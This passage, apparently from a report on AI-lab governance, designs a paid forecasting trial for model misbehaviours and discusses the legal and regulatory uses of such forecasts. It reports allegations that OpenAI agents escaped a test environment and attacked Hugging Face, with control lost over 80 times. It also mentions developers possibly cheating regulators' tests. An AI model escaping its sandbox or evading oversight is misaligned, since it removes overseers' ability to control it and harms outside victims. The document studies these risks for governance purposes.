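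For a question that suits both methods, the company can collect sealed individual forecasts first and then open a small market with their average as the starting price. If the price moves from 4% to 15% in the following week, somebody has probably learned something new, and managers should ask what it is before the launch meeting. The bonus for the sealed forecasts has to be much larger than the possible trading profits, or engineers will leave their best information out of their forecasts and trade on it afterwards.

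## Running a trial and deciding who sees the forecasts

A company can find out in a year whether paying for accuracy improves forecasts of common misbehaviours, but a year is too short to test forecasts of rare disasters. The example here is a laboratory with 3,000 staff that releases a model every three months. No laboratory appears to have published the costs of such a trial, so the figures here are assumptions that a designer should replace with the company's own.

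### A year with four releases

1. In the first two months, the independent risk executive recruits 24 teams of five from training, testing, security and product. Members of the release committee, which decides on launches, can't take part, and neither can the measurement team that settles the questions.
2. For the releases in months 2 and 5, all 120 people forecast and see their scores, but nobody earns anything for accuracy.
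3. In month 7, a lottery puts 12 teams in a paid group and 12 in a comparison group. Drawing whole teams means that paid and unpaid colleagues don't work side by side.
4. For the releases in months 8 and 11, members of the paid group earn $7,500 per release for matching the baseline, more for beating it and less for doing worse. Members of the comparison group receive a flat $7,500 per release, so the groups differ only in whether accuracy affects their pay.
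5. The last rates settle around the end of the year, and the board receives the results a month later.

The unpaid phase shows how widely scores vary, which the company must know to choose a scale that rarely pushes a bonus below zero. It also shows whether the same people do well twice. Chan suggests using low-stakes internal trials to vary how much time, information or computing power forecasters have. The company could collect one forecast before people see the simulation's results and another afterwards, to learn what the forecasters add to the simulation.

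Each release has eight questions about rates and four about incidents. The company scores the incident forecasts but doesn't pay for them, because it takes hundreds of questions to tell who is good at forecasting rare harms, and because nobody should profit from an incident during a trial. Anyone in either group who finds a fault and gets a repair accepted receives $1,000, and everyone then makes new forecasts for the repaired model.

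| Cost | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy bonuses | 60 people, two releases, $7,500 on average | $900,000 |
| Flat payments | 60 people, two releases, $7,500 | $900,000 |
| Reserve | In case the paid group beats the baseline easily | $300,000 |
| Repairs | 240 at $1,000 | $240,000 |
| Forecasters' time | 120 people, four releases, six hours at $200 | $576,000 |
| Measurement team | Four people at $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
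| Outside doctors, panel and auditor | | $400,000 |
| Computing | 40 million responses at a quarter of a cent | $100,000 |

The trial would cost about $5 million, or 0.4% of the salary bill if the average salary is $400,000. About 40% of the total pays for finding out the true answers. A company that already monitors its models closely would spend less.

The measurement team settles the questions under the rules described earlier, and internal audit hears appeals. Only the board's audit committee can stop the trial early, and it should do so if somebody tampers with the logs or a manager punishes someone for a forecast. Executives responsible for a launch can complain to the committee but can't cancel the trial, because managers have shut down internal markets that produced bad news.

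### Deciding beforehand what counts as success

By the end of the year, the people who set up the trial will want it to have worked, so the risk executive should file the thresholds with internal audit before anyone makes a forecast. The table covers the two paid releases, which together have 16 rates. A warning here means an average forecast of at least twice the baseline rate, or an incident forecast above 5%.

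| What to measure | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Paid teams score at least 12% better than unpaid teams, and better than the baseline | Paid teams score no better than the baseline |
| Bias by direction | At most 11 of the paid group's 16 average forecasts miss on the same side | 13 or more miss on the same side |
| Harms found | Paid teams find at least as many confirmed faults as unpaid teams | Paid teams find a third fewer |
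| Warnings acted on | The committee answers 90% in writing before launch, and at least 20% lead to a change | It answers fewer than 70%, or changes nothing |
| Willingness to report | The share of paid staff who say they would report a risk that could delay a launch holds up as well as among unpaid staff | It falls by 15 points more than among unpaid staff |

The 12% threshold is a rough figure, set at twice the standard error of the gap between two groups of 12 teams. That standard error is about 6% if team scores have a standard deviation of 15% of the average. The calculation ignores luck in the 16 outcomes, so a result near the threshold is weak evidence. If errors were independent, an unbiased group would have 13 or more of its 16 errors on the same side only about 2% of the time. Slightly more overestimates than underestimates would be normal, because the likelihood score rewards forecasting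 the mean, and a few surges raise the mean of a rate above its median.

In the survey, 15 points is only nine people out of 60, and people may claim to be braver than they are. The company should also count the concerns that members of each group actually raise.

If the forecasts meet the accuracy threshold and no other measure fails, the company can extend the scheme to more teams. If the paid and unpaid teams both beat the baseline by about the same amount, it should keep scoring forecasts but drop the bonus. This outcome is quite likely, given that the drug company's product managers exaggerated less even before their pay had changed. If the paid teams find far fewer faults or become less willing to report risks, the company should stop paying for accuracy, however good the forecasts are. If the results fall between the thresholds, it can continue the trial for at most two more releases.

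### A forecast as evidence in court

The company's lawyers may object before the forecasting trial starts. If an engineer writes that a model has a 30% chance of breaking into someone's systems and it later does, the victim's lawyers could use that forecast against the company.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, it covers only harms that are foreseeable. A well-known American test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, treats a company as negligent if

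**cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss**

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a version of this test and notes that scholars dispute it. Suppose a repair costs $200,000 and a data leak would cost customers $5 million. If the company's engineers forecast a 10% chance of a leak, the expected loss is $500,000, and the company should have made the repair. If they forecast 1%, the expected loss is $50,000, and the forecast helps the defence. Without a forecast, both sides would have to hire experts to argue about the probability.

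In legal claims over harm caused by AI, foreseeability is often the hardest part to prove. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's autonomy can protect the people behind it from liability, because it obscures what they intended and could foresee. A dated forecast of the harm would remove much of that protection by showing that they could foresee it.

It could also increase the damages. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a company can cite its investigation of a risk as proof of reasonable care. But the same records can help prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. He adds that makers of other dangerous products often test them because a regulator expects it, whereas AI companies face much less such pressure.

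### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

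California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, not for negligence, so the case may not settle how courts will treat foreseeability in a negligence claim. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of victims' losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

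California made this argument without an internal forecast. It relied partly on OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and it quoted current and former employees on the risk of losing control of AI. The same month, four campaign groups sued five AI companies. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Plaintiffs are therefore already using probability forecasts as evidence, including ones executives gave in public.

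Suppose OpenAI had asked thirty engineers in June for the chance that an agent would escape its test environment and attack another company. If the average had been 40% and the company had not then fixed the environment, that forecast would have been the state's best evidence. An average of 1% would have helped OpenAI argue that its best-informed staff had not expected the attack, though the state could still have pointed to the warning signs. The worst document for a company is a high forecast that nobody answered, which is another reason to require the release committee to respond to every warning in writing.

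### What legal privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege is unlikely to keep the forecasts out of court, even if lawyers run the scheme, as they may propose. In the United States, the privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. An engineer's forecast for a launch decision has a business purpose, and sending a copy to a lawyer doesn't change that.

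Courts have made this distinction in cybersecurity cases. According to Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, a federal court ruled in 2021 that the law firm Clark Hill could not withhold a report on a breach of its systems, because the report's real purpose was to get technical expertise rather than legal advice. JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* reports a suggestion that privilege may protect documents created after a breach better than other security records. If so, forecasts may get less protection, because they are always written before the harm.

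Lawyers can make matters worse if they try to change what researchers write. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ordered Meta to hand over four internal documents about its research on teenagers. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes how the company's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work while Meta was already being sued over harm to teenagers. Privilege doesn't cover advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. The judge found probable cause to believe this had happened, but did not find that it had. The D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn the order in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

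A federal judge viewed similar evidence differently, ruling that messages in which Meta's lawyers urged changes to a slide deck remained privileged but that Meta had to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that another federal judge refused to let the company use privilege to broadly block a former researcher's testimony. By analogy, a company may be able to keep its lawyers' comments on a forecast confidential, but it should expect to hand over the engineer's original forecast. The engineer may also have to testify about it after leaving the company.

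The anonymous forecasts used to check for strategic pessimism have the same weakness. An outside firm that promises to keep names from managers may still have to give them to a court. The firm should delete the records linking names to forecasts as soon as it has paid the forecasters. It should set this schedule before any dispute arises, because deleting records once a lawsuit is likely can lead to penalties.

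### Whether the legal risk will silence forecasters

Cybersecurity is a discouraging precedent. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how lawyers handle cyberattacks on their clients. According to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers told the researchers they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for example by marking them with red labels. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes a law firm that advised clients to consider having no investigative reports.

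Lawyers who gave AI engineers the same advice would tell them to write "elevated risk" instead of "30%". Nobody can score "elevated risk", so the scheme would stop working even if the company never cancelled it. Engineers would also be cautious for their own reasons, since few would accept a day of questioning under oath for a few thousand dollars. Some would forecast low to avoid leaving an alarming document, and others would forecast high so that nobody could later accuse them of missing the danger.

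A company can also be liable for failing to find out about a danger. In 1932 Judge Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites the case as a precedent for AI because the owners were liable even though tugs commonly went without radios. An AI company that could have asked its engineers about a danger and chose not to may be in a similar position. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) proposes that courts ask whether an AI system was used where unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm. Under that test, a company could hardly excuse itself by saying that nobody had predicted the exact failure.

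Ramakrishnan found that AI developers facing claims about a model's dangerous behaviour argued that they had taken reasonable care. He found no case in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour, and he thinks that defence would fail. He also thinks a company would invite punitive damages if it justified releasing a dangerous model by saying it had been unable to reduce the risk. If he is right, companies lose less by recording forecasts than their lawyers fear, because they would give up a defence they don't use.

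The reply is convincing for dangers the whole industry knows about, such as agents that escape from test environments. It is weaker for a new kind of harm, where the forecast may be the only evidence that anyone at the company had thought of it. Ramakrishnan himself expects liability to discourage companies from investigating such risks. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for companies that failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harm, but doubts that any change to liability could fully solve the problem. He would also have the law require companies to investigate such risks under independent supervision.

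Until then, a company has a fairly good legal case for collecting forecasts if it intends to act on them. Otherwise, it is probably safer without them, and its lawyers would be right to object. Either way, the company should tell participants before they join that a court may one day read what they write, and promise to pay for their lawyers if that happens.

### What each reader should see

The release committee needs the most detail, because it can still delay the launch. It should get the average forecast, the spread and every written reason, but not the forecasters' names, so that a senior engineer's number doesn't outweigh a junior engineer's better evidence. If the reasons reveal who wrote them, the risk executive can edit them.

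Each quarter, the risk executive should send a shorter record directly to the board, covering the warnings, the committee's answers and what happened afterwards. If the committee launched five models despite forecasts of serious harm and was lucky each time, only someone who sees all five decisions together will notice. Directors are harder to excuse once they have read a warning, so they have a reason to ask what management did about it.

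Regulators could learn a lot from settled forecasts, and a company could show the EU's AI Office its trial as an example of the incentives that Measure 8.3 of the European code encourages. The public should get the same record later than regulators do. A live forecast might move a listed company's share price or help attackers decide where to look, but one that settled six months ago reveals much less and still helps outsiders check whether the company understands its own products. The company should wait until after the trial to publish, because engineers who expect their forecasts to make headlines will choose different numbers.

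### Giving forecasts regulatory force

In Chan's hypothetical licensing system, a regulator would use a developer's accuracy to decide how far to trust its claims. If the developer's predictions were little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release until the predictions improved. The company would therefore want its engineers to be accurate, which is also what the bonus rewards. Chan notes that developers would also have a stronger reason to cheat by running the regulator's tests in secret.

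Other proposals attach consequences to the forecast itself. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that an outside agency run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if current plans went ahead. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in developing advanced models. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

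Abaluck's questions are as carefully defined as a market contract. One is whether, if OpenAI released a future model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, an AI-assisted biological incident would kill at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause. He does not settle what probability should trigger a pause, but thinks a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action.

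In June 2026 he found that the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the median member of the public, but still less accurate than superforecasters. He would therefore test the forecasting models on frequent events first and supplement them with superforecasters. He would also use internal markets, in which laboratories give employees money and require them to trade with it.

Abaluck's forecasters own no shares and don't need promotions, so they avoid most of the conflicts of interest that staff have. But they read what staff write, and an engineer who records a worrying test result could help trigger a pause that costs colleagues a lot of money. The engineer may therefore mention the result only in conversation. Abaluck proposes penalties for deliberate concealment, up to criminal charges, but these would be hard to apply to someone who never wrote a worry down.

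The effect would be worse if staff forecasts triggered the pause directly. In the earlier example of thirty engineers whose forecasts are averaged, holding $15,000 in shares led each to report a risk half a percentage point too low. If a regulatory pause cost each of them ten times as much, they would report 5 points too low, and anyone who believed the risk was 5% or less would report zero.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a way to use developers' estimates without this problem. Developers would pay the government a compulsory insurance fee for each large training run, and the government would set the fee using a survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would reward answers that are more common than respondents predicted, which encourages honesty if most others are honest too. Because developers would want to understate the risk, the government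 could ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. Trout points out that developers could still collude to keep everyone's fees low, but that each would gain by reporting risks that raise its competitors' fees. That could also tempt them to exaggerate, so most of the respondents would have to be independent experts.

A regulator that wants honest forecasts from inside a company should judge the company by how accurate its past forecasts were, and should ask people outside the company for the forecasts that trigger a pause. It could still require the company to give those outsiders the same test results that its engineers saw.
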